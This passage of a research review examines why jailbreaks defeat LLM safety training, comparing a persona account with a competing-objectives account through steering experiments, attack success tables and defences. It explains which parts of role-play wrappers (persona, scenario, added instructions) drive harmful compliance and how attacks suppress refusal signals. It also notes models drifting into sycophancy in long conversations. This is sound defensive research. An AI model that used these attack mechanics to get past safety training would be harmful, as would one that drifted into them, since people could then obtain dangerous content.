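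The persona account predicts this result, and the instruction to play the character stayed in the prompt throughout. However, Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the effect of the persona description. A diluted instruction has less influence, so the two-way account, through competing objectives, also predicts that refusal will recover. Separating the explanations would require weakening the character without weakening the instruction, or the reverse.

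Lu and colleagues saw a small version of the same recovery. Qwen, playing a broker of insider information, answered a series of unethical questions. Several ordinary requests for explanations then brought it back to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns. The effect of a long conversation on safety therefore depends on its content. Practical tasks tend to move the model back toward the Assistant persona, while emotional or introspective talk tends to move it away.

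This account is complicated by evidence that models can shift away from the usual assistant manner during real coding sessions. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions with coding agents and tested how models responded to personal questions at various points. A model that disclaims having preferences in a fresh chat might name Python as its favourite language after hours of debugging. On one representative session, 17 of 23 models shifted away from the assistant manner by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift appeared early and did not keep growing. In later tests of newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

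Lu and colleagues had found that coding keeps models near the Assistant persona, but the two studies measured different things. Ding and colleagues scored how a model talks about itself, not whether it refuses. Steering along the one internal axis they tested did not reproduce their scores. The size of the shift also depends on the judge, and across the full set of sessions, the judges disagreed even on its direction. A model that says it likes Python has changed how it talks about itself, but these results don't show that it has become less safe.

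### Harmlessness outside the Assistant's lines

Under a strict version of the persona account, harmlessness is a trait of one character, so the model should show it only when writing that character's lines.

Marks and colleagues report results that contradict this. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the heading and first step of a document on making a biological weapon, with no user and no Assistant. It always changed the subject. They also had it continue a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a harmless task and a harmful one. In one example, it wrote the result that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. The base model generally treated the coin as fair.

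Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, repeated the coin test on open models. The bias was close to zero in most base models, appeared in most aligned ones and generally grew with model size. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, whose developers released every stage of training, the bias arose mainly during direct preference optimisation on chat replies. It never appeared in a sister model that went through the same stages but whose preference data ranked reasoning instead of conduct.

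Marks and colleagues suggest "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes. Post-training may instead have changed the predictor, so that the preference no longer belongs to any character. Nguyen's results do not show which explanation is correct. Under either one, a new character may inherit some of the Assistant's reluctance, which fits the shared core that Danilov and colleagues found.

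Refusal may also depend less on characters the base model had already learned than the account implies. Marks and colleagues cite earlier work that found features specific to post-trained models. These features were rare, under 1% of the total in one case, but often related to refusal, so post-training may have created some of the mechanisms for refusing.

### Optimised nonsense strings

The hardest case for the persona account to explain is the optimised suffix, which is often a string of scrambled words and punctuation. A threat, a sob story or a role might change how a character behaves, but it is much less plausible that the model would predict compliance from a helpful assistant because a request ends in gibberish.

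Marks and colleagues accept that this seems to contradict their persona account. They reply that such strings exploit "bugs" in the network, so the model still attempts to portray the Assistant but does it badly, as a drunk author might with a character. They add that the strings work by producing a compliant opening, and that the persona account explains what follows it.

The second part of the reply is sound, but it means that something other than characters must explain the first few tokens of the answer. The problem with the first part is that if attacks that look like a change of character count as evidence for the account, and all other attacks count as bugs, no successful attack can count against it. A supporter could even argue the opposite, that the string makes the model simulate a more pliable Assistant, and that explanation would fit the observation equally well.

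Marks and colleagues do not present the persona selection model as complete. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, expresses confidence only that it is an important part of how current assistants behave. A partial account may have exceptions if someone can identify them before seeing the result. Researchers could do this by measuring the model's position on the Assistant Axis. If a nonsense string moves the model away from the Assistant before it has written anything, the string has changed the character. If the model stays near the Assistant and complies anyway, the bug explanation gains support. Until someone measures this across a range of attacks, saying that "the rendering was corrupted" mostly restates that the attack worked.

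### Role-play, drift and the two-way account

Wei and colleagues classed role-play attacks as a case of competing objectives, because a model that follows the instruction to stay in character has to answer the request. The persona evidence does not contradict this.

The persona account helps explain why some role-play instructions conflict with safety training more than others, which the older account leaves out. "Play an angel" and "play a demon" are equally clear instructions, and a model has about the same reason to follow each. Predicting that only the second will conflict much with safety training requires knowing what demons are like. The persona account supplies this knowledge and explains where the model gets it. For role-play, then, the two accounts describe the same failure at different levels. The instruction leads the model to change character, and the change of character affects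 the reply. Results from activation capping support the second step, since capping reduced harm while the instruction remained in place.

Unprompted drift is a better candidate for a different kind of failure, because no one disguises a request and often no one makes a forbidden one. The distressed user, for example, did not ask Llama for anything that a safety example would have taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues set out to explain how attackers obtain answers that a model would otherwise withhold, so unprompted drift is strictly outside their scope.

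Their two causes could still explain the drift. Safety training may include few long conversations with people who are isolated or losing touch with reality, which would make drift a case of mismatched generalization. Or training may reward warmth and agreement so strongly that they outweigh caution, which would make it a conflict of objectives. Lu and colleagues describe Qwen's replies about consciousness as sycophantic, which supports the second explanation. The first seems at least as likely, but no one has compared the drifting conversations with the models' safety data, so both explanations are only plausible.

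The persona account differs from both others in the effects it predicts for a remedy. Suppose developers trained a model to stay steady in conversations with distressed users, but added no examples about philosophy. If drift comes only from gaps in training coverage, the model should improve mostly in conversations like the new examples. If the training instead ties the model more firmly to the Assistant persona, the model should also drift less when a user presses it about its inner life.

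## How persona acts on refusal inside the model

Steering a model towards the Assistant makes its replies less harmful, yet the Assistant Axis is nearly at right angles to the direction that controls refusal. Persona and refusal may therefore be two mechanisms that interact. Alternatively, there may be only one mechanism, and a persona stops refusals by weakening the refusal signal. Adding the signal back could distinguish these explanations. If the persona only weakens the signal, adding more should restore refusals. If the persona leaves the signal intact but keeps it from affecting the answer, adding more should help only at points the persona's influence doesn't reach.

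In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (June 2026), Zhong and Li ran this kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 313 harmful prompts.

### Steering towards compliance

Zhong and Li computed a *compliant-persona direction* as the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that told it to share what it knows in full and on prompts that told it to withhold and deflect. They added this direction at layer 20 (of 32 in Llama and 28 in Qwen), then tried to restore refusals either by adding a refusal direction, computed as Arditi and colleagues had done, or by removing the projection along the persona direction. The table gives the share of prompts that each model refused.

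| Intervention | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant push at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Push, with refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Push, with refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Push, with refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 70.0% |
| Push, with persona removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Push, with persona removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
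| Push, with persona removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Push, with persona removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Push, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The push nearly eliminated refusals in Llama. Removing the persona component at layer 20 restored them almost completely, while removing a random direction had no effect.

The figure of 96.8% is less informative than it looks, because at layer 20 the removal comes immediately after the addition. For an activation x, a push of size a and a persona direction v̂ of length one,

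(x + a v̂) − ((x + a v̂) · v̂) v̂ = x − (x · v̂) v̂

The removal deletes the push whatever its size, so the result shows only that Llama can refuse without whatever it normally has along that direction. Removal at layer 18 could not have worked, because the push comes later. The rows for layers 22 and 24 are the informative ones. At layer 22, two layers after the push, its effect in Llama still depended mostly on the persona component. At layer 24, removal recovered only about half of the refusals, presumably because the layers in between had already acted on the push.

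Fewer than half of the refusals Llama lost under steering became harmful answers. Graders judged 42.2% of the steered replies harmful, and another 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off-topic. Every steered reply to 50 harmless questions was coherent, so steering did not make the model incoherent in general. The effect was weaker in Qwen, which still refused 31.9% of the prompts. Qwen's results are also harder to interpret, because a quarter of its replies were neither refusals nor harmful even without steering.

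The experiment lacks a control for *adding* a random direction of the same size at layer 20, the comparison that mattered in Kwon's work on forced openings. Removing a random direction is no substitute, because the push has almost no component along a random direction.

### After refusal has been computed

A refusal signal added at layer 14, before the persona push enters at layer 20, did not restore refusals in either model. A signal added at layer 22, after the push, restored some refusals in Llama and all of them in Qwen. If the persona worked by preventing the model from computing a refusal signal, adding one at layer 14 should have restored refusals. Zhong and Li conclude that the model does compute the signal and that the persona acts as a gate, which determines whether the signal reaches the answer.

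Part of this conclusion follows from the experiment's design. An edit at layer 20 cannot change what earlier layers compute from the prompt, so any refusal signal Llama had formed before layer 20 was bound to survive until then. The experiment shows that a late edit can override a refusal already under way. A persona described in a prompt might work differently, because the model processes the description from the first layer.

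Adding the early refusal signal also seems to do damage of its own. Llama refused 85.9% of the prompts when Zhong and Li removed the persona component at layer 22, but only 31.9% when they also added the early signal. When they added the signal without removing the persona component, Llama Guard flagged 98.1% of Llama's replies as unsafe, but GPT-4o gave the replies an average score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much harmful information they contained. The replies were evidently not useful answers to harmful requests. Zhong and Li accept that early addition may cause a separate failure, and they base their claim on the removal results instead.

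The late repair could have partly succeeded even without a gate. Zhao suggested that the refusal direction mainly makes refusal words more likely. If so, pushing the model towards those words in layers near the output might work whatever the persona is doing. Zhong and Li counted a reply as a refusal if a stock refusal phrase appeared in its first 500 characters. After the repair at layers 22 and 24, Llama Guard flagged at least 44% of Llama's "refusals" as unsafe, so many of them may have been refusals only in their opening words.

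### Compliance and the Assistant

Zhong and Li infer that the compliant persona does not simply cancel refusal, because the two directions are far from opposite. If they were exactly opposite, their cosine would be −1, and adding one would subtract the other. At layer 20, the cosine was −0.180 in Llama and −0.279 in Qwen, or angles of about 100 and 106 degrees.

This is likely but not certain, because the effect depends on the push's size as well as its angle. A push of length s whose cosine with the refusal direction is c changes the activation's extent along that direction by s × c. If an activation extends 2 units along the refusal direction, a push of length 10 at a cosine of −0.28 subtracts 2.8, more than the original 2. Measuring how far activations still extend along the refusal direction after the push would settle this.

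The compliant persona is also nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis, with cosines of +0.100 in Llama and +0.127 in Qwen. The positive signs mean that the push moved both models slightly towards the Assistant, if it moved them along that axis at all. A model can therefore become more compliant without moving away from the Assistant. This is consistent with the persona selection model, in which some possible Assistants are more compliant than others. But the result does little to explain what happens when a model plays a demon or drifts away from the Assistant in a long conversation.

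"Persona" may overstate what this direction represents. It comes from contrasting instructions to answer with instructions not to, so "readiness to answer" describes it at least as well. Zhong and Li also computed directions for eight traits, including evil, patient and arrogant, and found that steering along them changed the hostility and emotional tone of replies as expected. They did not test whether any of the eight suppresses refusal.

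### Role-play prompts taken apart

Real role-play attacks work through the prompt and usually contain more than a character. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) wrote four role-play wrappers and divided each into a persona, a scenario that frames the request, and added instructions about the task and the form of the answer. They then tested harmful requests from two standard sets with all eight combinations of these parts, keeping each request unchanged. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

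| Text around the request | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The persona alone raised the rate of harmful answers by only 3.7 percentage points, but it added 31.2 points when the scenario was already present. Without a persona, the scenario and instructions together produced harmful answers to nearly two-thirds of the requests. When the average included a fourth model, Qwen3-14B, adding the persona to the scenario and instructions raised the rate by 12.4 points. That increase could become a decrease if the grading model's labels for ambiguous replies were changed, but the large effects of the scenario and the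 instructions persist even under the most unfavourable relabelling.

The persona account explains only a small part of the failure in these attacks. Its supporters could answer that a scenario implies a speaker even if the prompt never names one. The personas here were also professionals with a plausible interest in the topic, and a more lawless character might have had a larger effect on its own.

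Chowdhury and colleagues also measured what the wrappers did inside the models. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same topic and grammatical form. This reduces the problem of prompt endings that Chang and colleagues had found. With r for the average difference between harmful and harmless requests without a wrapper, and d for the same difference inside the wrapper, their score is

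(d · r) / (r · r)

A score of 1 means the wrapper left the difference as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of the difference remains along that direction. If r is (4, 0) and d is (1, 1), the score is 4/16, or 0.25.

In the late layers, on one of the two request sets, when the wrapper had turned a refusal into some other reply, the score was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request's tokens but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the assistant's answer. When the model still refused, the score at those later tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Chowdhury and colleagues call the drop *safety-relay attenuation*. Some of the difference between the two positions comes from the architecture, since text after a request cannot affect the activations on the request, so the difference between successful and failed attacks at the same position is better evidence.

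If role-play only kept the model from acting on refusal, the refusal signal should remain strong, at least until the point where it is blocked. A weak signal at the start of the answer does not quite fit that explanation. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakening for prompt-based jailbreaks in general. In a Llama model trained to have several refusal directions, these attacks reduced the activations' similarity to five of them by 10% to 58%, averaged over all layers.

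### Repairs at the start of the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether the lost contrast matters by adding the missing part, r − d, to the activations on the tokens that introduce the answer. With the best settings, Llama again refused every request that any of the four wrappers had stopped it from refusing. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, the best repairs restored between 71% and 100% of refusals. In Qwen3, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 100 percentage points depending on the wrapper. These are best cases, because the researchers tried many layers and strengths on the same requests they had used to compute the repair.

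In Llama-3.1-8B, the repairs worked best at layers 10 and 11, but Zhong and Li found that adding a refusal signal at layer 14 of the same model had no effect. These results are compatible if refusal was weakened at different layers in the two experiments. Zhong and Li injected the persona at layer 20, after the layer-14 signal. A role-play prompt can weaken refusal well before layer 20, so a repair at layer 10 has no later push to overcome. Further experiments on Llama point to the same region. Chowdhury and colleagues copied the outputs of three attention heads at layer 15 from a run without the scenario into a run with it, and harmful answers fell by 56.2 points on requests they had not used to choose the heads. Ordinary role-play prompts therefore probably do not act mainly at the late gate, at least in this model.

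In another test, they subtracted each component's average effect on the activations at the start of the answer and measured the result on separate requests. Subtracting the scenario's effect reduced harmful answers by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model, when the prompt contained no persona. With a persona present, the same kind of edit reduced them much less in Llama (14.1 points instead of 54.5) and Qwen2.5 (10.1 instead of 36.5), but nearly as much in Gemma. Subtracting the persona's own effect reduced harmful answers by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, but did not reduce them in the two Qwen models. A persona seems to make the other components' effects harder to undo, even where subtracting its own effect changes little.

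The scenario edit also raised refusals of harmless requests in the same wrappers by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. The activations at the start of the answer clearly influence refusal, but this edit makes the models refuse more in general and does not restore the link between harm and refusal. Kwon found the same limitation when adding a harm direction during an answer.

### Acting on both directions

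If prompted personas both weaken the refusal signal and interfere with its use, a repair should need to address both. Bosco and Srinivasan tested this on two models with different designs in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (September 2026). Mistral-7B is an ordinary transformer, which moves information between tokens by attention. Falcon-Mamba-7B has no attention and carries information forward in a running state. They computed a persona direction from what a role-play wrapper adds to a harmful prompt, then strengthened refusal, suppressed the persona, or did both. The table gives the attack success rate for a role-play attack on Falcon-Mamba and a stronger persona attack on Mistral.

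| Intervention | Falcon-Mamba | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 97% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77% |
| Suppress the persona | 79.5% | 96% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5% |

Suppressing the persona had almost no effect alone but was very effective once refusal was stronger. This would happen if the wrapper had weakened the refusal signal and the persona was also blocking what remained. In Zhong and Li's experiment, where the model had computed its refusal signal from an undisguised request, removing the persona component was enough by itself.

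However, a single mechanism with a threshold could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model refuses once some internal score reaches 10, the attack leaves the score at 4, and the two edits add 4 and 3. Neither edit is enough alone, but together they bring the score to 11. The results are therefore consistent with two mechanisms but don't rule out one.

When one version of the edit strengthened refusal alone in Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 replies opened with a disclaimer, up from 13 without the edit, yet a grader still judged 30% of the replies harmful. Some disowned illegal activity and then gave the instructions. A single decision to refuse or comply, made before the answer begins, cannot explain this, because the model started to refuse and then complied. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that the role-play context keeps reinstating the character as the model writes. The model's tendency to continue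 the text it has just written should have favoured refusal, but the character described earlier in the prompt apparently outweighed it.

In the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, their role-play direction had cosines between +0.52 and +0.76 with the refusal direction, while Zhong and Li's compliant persona pointed slightly away from refusal in the same Llama model. The two "persona" directions are evidently different things. Zhong and Li's captures readiness to answer, while the role-play direction captures everything that a jailbreak wrapper adds, which may include signs that the request is suspicious.

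Removing a persona component that has a cosine of 0.76 with refusal also weakens any push along the refusal direction, leaving only 1 − 0.76², or about 42%, of it. In the output of the attention layers, before the model adds it to the residual stream, the cosine for the same attack on Mistral was −0.02, so practically all of the push remains. The combined defence worked with directions taken from this output but failed completely in the residual stream. It also failed in two other models, one recurrent and one that mixes attention with a running state. Whether persona and refusal look like one mechanism or two depends partly on where in the network researchers measure them.

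### One persona, different effects

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, found that a persona's effect varies from one attack to the next. If the persona controlled a simple gate, its effect should be fairly consistent. They prepared three kinds of attack against each of seven models under the default settings, then kept the attack text fixed and changed only the system prompt, using five personality descriptions based on the "Big Five" traits from psychology.

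Telling Llama-2-7B to be conscientious raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58%. The same description added 4 percentage points to a second attack's success rate and nothing to the third's. Personalities sometimes made a model safer, as when the most protective one cut an attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from the default 54% to 2%. Without an attack, no model answered a harmful request under any of the personalities, which agrees with the role-play study, where a persona alone had a small effect.

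Some of the decreases may have occurred because an attack tuned to the default prompt can become less effective when the prompt changes. That would not explain why success rates often rose. Exact wording also matters. In Llama-2-13B, the original description of an agreeable character lowered one attack's success rate from 14% to 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18.4%. Differences between traits still accounted for about 74% of the variation among the paraphrases, so a description's meaning has a consistent effect for a given model and attack.

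Park and colleagues also trained a probe on the activations just before the answer to predict whether an attack would succeed. Across the default prompt and the five personalities, the average position along the probe's axis correlated with the attack success rate at 0.94. However, this correlation covers only six points, and the axis was fitted to separate success from failure. On 15 role prompts written by ordinary users, the correlation dropped to 0.61. Still, the results suggest that much of a persona's effect is already present before the first word of the answer.

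These results are hard to reconcile with any account in which a character is safe or unsafe in itself. A defender of the persona account could say that a conscientious character follows orders carefully and is therefore vulnerable to attacks that give detailed orders. Nobody predicted this vulnerability, and the explanation would need testing on new attacks.

### A gate as the place where objectives compete

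Competing objectives could explain a gate on refusal. Instructions to comply and recognition of harm would each produce a signal, and the gate would be the point in the network where one of them prevails. Zhong and Li's persona direction fits this explanation especially well because it came from contrasting instructions to answer with instructions to withhold. The gate would then be the mechanism behind the conflict described in the 2023 account. Researchers have made refusals disappear and return without changing the prompt, but evidence linking the gate to training is still missing. Comparing copies of a model whose training rewarded instruction-following and refusal to different degrees could provide it.

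Park and colleagues suggest instead that safety training may not generalize evenly to models in unusual states. This is mismatched generalization, with the system prompt as the unfamiliar part of the input. Developers could test this explanation by including refusals under many system prompts in the safety data, then measuring whether personas left out of that data still changed attack success.

Competing objectives would be the wrong explanation if a persona suppressed refusal when nothing was competing with it. To test this, researchers could give the model a harmful request along with an instruction to decline it and explain why, so that following the instruction and being safe require the same reply. They could then steer the model along a direction for a trait such as callousness, computed from prompts that never mention answering or refusing. The compliant direction would be unsuitable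 because adding it may amount to giving the model a competing instruction. If the callous model supplied the harmful material anyway, and a random vector of the same size did not have this effect, the persona itself would be suppressing refusal.

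## Whether kinds of attack match kinds of internal failure

Role-play prompts seem to weaken a model's refusal signal and also to interfere with what remains of it. Other attacks may work differently. If the two kinds of attack in the two-way account reflect a real difference inside the model, they might affect its internal activity in different ways.

The simplest version of this prediction uses the harm and refusal signals that Zhao and colleagues separated. If the cause is competing objectives, the model should still represent the request as harmful but fail to refuse, because the wrapper only adds pressure to comply. If the cause is mismatched generalization, the model should not represent the request as harmful, because it never learned to recognise harmful requests in this form, and so it should form no refusal signal.

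Wei and colleagues did not claim that each class of attack matches one kind of internal failure. Their two classes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, describe data and training, and either could produce either kind of internal failure. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) discuss attacks that succeed even though the harm signal stays fairly high. They suggest that mismatched generalization could explain these attacks, if recognising the harm does not trigger refusal, and that competing objectives could too, if instruction-following dominates. A mismatch between attack classes and internal failures would therefore not refute the account of training, but it would make an attack's class a poor guide to what fails inside the model, and so to which defence will work.

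### Three attacks and two signals

*HARC* measures both signals in Llama-3.1-8B for successful prompts from three attacks. The persona attack has the model play a character without restrictions. In the rewording attack, another model rephrases the request until a version works. The code disguise hides the request in a programming task. The table shows both signals at a late layer, before the model writes anything, and the class that the two-way account would most naturally assign to each attack.

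| | Refusal signal active | Refusal signal suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm signal active** | Plain harmful request, which the model refuses | Persona attack: competing objectives |
| **Harm signal suppressed** | Rewording attack: probably mismatched generalization | Code disguise: mismatched generalization |

The persona attack and the code disguise match the prediction. The rewording attack doesn't, because the model forms a refusal signal without registering the harm, then answers anyway. It is also uncertain which class the rewording attack belongs to. A rephrased request in ordinary English may be close to what safety training covers, and the new wording may add reasons to comply. If so, the attack would be a case of competing objectives.

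The pattern is less clear-cut in Qwen-2.5-7B. The persona and rewording attacks each leave both signals at moderate to high levels, while the code disguise again looks like a harmless request. So only the code disguise leaves much the same trace in both models.

The harm signal may be partly an artefact. Chang and colleagues found that a harm direction computed at the last token of the instruction can mostly measure how the prompt ends. *HARC* uses this position, and takes its harmful and harmless prompts from two different collections, which may differ in style and punctuation. The rewording attack pushes the harm signal below its level for harmless prompts, most strongly in the first and last few layers. *HARC* attributes this to rewordings that resemble educational or safety-minded text. But the first few layers have processed little beyond individual words, so the effect there more likely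 reflects the prompts' final tokens.

### Recognition during the answer

The researchers also looked for harm recognition while the model writes. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer, then computed a harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and a refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers. The model normally refuses plain harmful requests, so they removed its refusal direction to get harmful answers.

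In both Llama and Qwen, answers to the persona and rewording attacks grouped with ordinary harmful answers. Answers to the code disguise showed a weaker signal that was still distinct from that of harmless answers. The models' internal signal of harm was therefore present in the answer even when it had been weak in the request.

A rephrased request may look innocent even when the instructions that answer it look harmful. The model reads those instructions as it writes them, but according to *HARC*, this signal of harm arrives too late for the model to switch to a refusal. That fits Kwon's finding that adding a harm direction restored some refusals early in an answer but few later on. It also fits the finding of Qi and colleagues that ordinary safety training gives a model little practice in stopping an answer it has started.

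The measurements show the order of events but not that an earlier signal would have prevented the answer. They may also overstate how strongly recognition returns, because the researchers compared each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked.

Matching kinds of attack to kinds of internal failure is harder when the model recognises harm late, because the result depends on when a researcher measures. Before the answer starts, the rewording attack looks like a failure to recognise harm. A few dozen tokens later, it looks like recognised harm without a refusal, which is the trace expected of competing objectives.

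### Training the two signals together

If at least one signal usually survives an attack, a developer could try to train the model so that harm recognition and refusal rise together. For each harmful training prompt, *HARC* adds the penalty

max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

where h is the cosine between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harm direction, r is the corresponding cosine for refusal at the end of the prompt, and m is a target of 0.5. A prompt with h = 0.6 and r = 0.1 gets a penalty of 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, which training can reduce only by raising the refusal signal. For harmless prompts, the penalty is max(0, h) + max(0, r), which pushes both signals down. Similar penalties apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that harm recognised late can still lead to refusal.

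The formula trains both signals to be high on the same prompts, but it doesn't make one depend on the other. Still, the harm and refusal directions moved closer together in the trained layers, which suggests that the signals became somewhat coupled.

The full method also includes ordinary refusal examples and a penalty for changing the model's output on harmless prompts. It trains only added parameters, about 1% of the model's total. Averaged over four attacks, it cut the success rate by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen-2.5-7B. The table compares it with fine-tuning on the same data using refusal examples alone.

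| Percentage | Llama: original | Llama: refusal examples | Llama: coupling | Qwen: original | Qwen: refusal examples | Qwen: coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording succeeds | 47.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 74.8 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| Persuasion succeeds | 65.5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 72.8 | 27.5 | 4.0 |
| Nested fiction succeeds | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 63.7 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Code disguise succeeds | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |
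| Average attack success | 43.0 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 63.2 | 25.7 | 13.3 |
| Harmless requests refused | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 33.9 | 2.6 |

Refusal examples alone achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in Llama and three-quarters in Qwen. The full method's clearest advantage is that it did not make the models refuse more harmless requests on this test. Even this may not come from coupling, because the comparison models lacked both coupling and the penalty for changing harmless output. Training a copy with that penalty but without coupling would show whether coupling is responsible. The four attacks tested do not include the persona attack from the analysis, though nested fiction resembles it.

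The results for the code disguise are more informative about the two-way account. Training on more refusals of plain requests made models much more resistant to persuasion and rewording, but more vulnerable to the code disguise. We would expect this if safety training doesn't cover the code disguise but comes closer to covering the other attacks. Coupling helped only a little, and *HARC* explains that coupling amplifies an existing signal and that disguised code produces almost none.

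The code disguise also worked on the original 70-billion-parameter Llama model 68.8% of the time, compared with 35.0% for the 8-billion version. Wei and colleagues had predicted that more capable models would have more gaps of this kind. Direct preference optimisation on ordinary safety data, with no special attention to code, produced a result that fits less well. It reduced the attack's success rate from 35.0% to 15.7% in Llama, though it hardly helped Qwen.

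### The same attacks in other models

In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues measured the effects of seven attacks on particular attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. In each of five models, they identified one head that contributes strongly to refusal words and another that contributes to affirmative ones. They scaled each head's activity so that 1 is the refusal head's average on plain harmful requests and the affirmation head's average on harmless requests. The table gives some of their results.

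| Attack | Llama-2-7B: refusal | Llama-2-7B: affirmation | Vicuna-7B: refusal | Vicuna-7B: affirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Optimised nonsense suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Rewording | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Code disguise | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

He and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks in general suppress refusal components and strengthen affirmative ones. Affirmative components are stronger throughout the table, but refusal components are not always suppressed. Llama 2's refusal head was as active under the nonsense suffix and the rewording attack as it was for plain requests. Since both heads were active, the failure looks more like affirmation outweighing refusal than a missing refusal signal, although other components may also have contributed less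 to refusal.

These traces do not follow the two classes either. Nested fiction, which would count as competing objectives under the two-way account, almost eliminated the refusal head's activity in Llama 2 but not in Vicuna. The code disguise roughly halved the head's activity in Llama 2 and left it unchanged in Vicuna. Vicuna is a version of Llama with different fine-tuning, and its important heads are in the same places, so the same attack can leave different traces even in closely related models.

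*JailbreakScope* and *HARC* both found that rewording can leave a refusal signal active, but they seem to disagree about harm. *JailbreakScope*'s probes classified reworded requests as harmful through to the final layers of Llama 2, while *HARC* found that the harm signal was suppressed in Llama 3.1. The two papers used different models and also measured at different token positions. *JailbreakScope* used the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found mostly information about refusal. Two of *JailbreakScope*'s three probes also had directions that corresponded to words such as "Sure" at one end and "cannot" at the other. Its probes may therefore have detected the refusal signal that both papers found.

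### Corrections that work across attacks

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from using a vector derived from one type of attack to block another. Ball and colleagues ran 282 harmful requests with and without a jailbreak wrapper and compared the model's activations at the last token of the instruction. The average difference for each attack type was its *jailbreak vector*. They then subtracted this vector from the activations while the model processed successful attacks of the same type or a different one.

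In Vicuna-13B, subtracting a jailbreak vector left between 0% and 13% of these attacks working, depending on the vector's source. A random vector of the same size left 66% working. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, no jailbreak vector left more than 1% working, while a random one left 61%. The vector derived from optimised nonsense suffixes blocked every example in the three models where Ball and colleagues tested it, including attacks in fluent English. Subtracting the vectors also made the models less capable, most noticeably Qwen, whose score on a general knowledge test fell by 16 percentage points.

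One thing the vectors share is a reduction in the harm signal. When Ball and colleagues removed the harm direction from the vectors before subtracting them, the share of attacks that still worked rose from 2% to 48% in Vicuna-13B and from 0% to 58% in Llama-2-13B. In MPT-7B, it rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%, so the effect of subtracting the vectors in that model must depend on something else. The attacks that lowered the harm signal most also did not have the highest success rates.

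Attacks that share a component can still change activations in distinguishable ways. An earlier version of Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), which studied only Vicuna-13B, found that the changes clustered by attack type, with one cluster for evil personas, another for style restrictions and a third, related to the personas, for fiction.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) compares models rather than attacks. Across 20 open-weight models and 33 attacks, a jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another if it was strong on the first and if the two models represented *harmless* prompts similarly. To test whether similarity causes transfer, the researchers trained one model on another's answers to harmless instructions, along with its own refusals of harmful ones. In one pair, this raised the similarity score from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that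 worked on the newly trained model then transferred better to the model it had imitated, even though the training data included none of that model's answers to harmful requests.

The researchers conclude that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in representations, "not merely" a failure of safety training to generalize. But the experiment only explains why two models share weaknesses, and leaves open why either model has them. If neither model was safety-trained on a certain kind of request, and both represent that request alike, the same prompt should get through in both.

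*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* found that persona attacks transferred between models far more often than cipher attacks, and concluded that cipher attacks rely on quirks of individual models. The two-way account already offers a reason for this difference. A cipher attack can work only on a model that can read the cipher, and models differ in this ability, as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did in 2023. Almost every chat model, however, can follow an instruction to play a character.

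### Predictions that fail on new attacks

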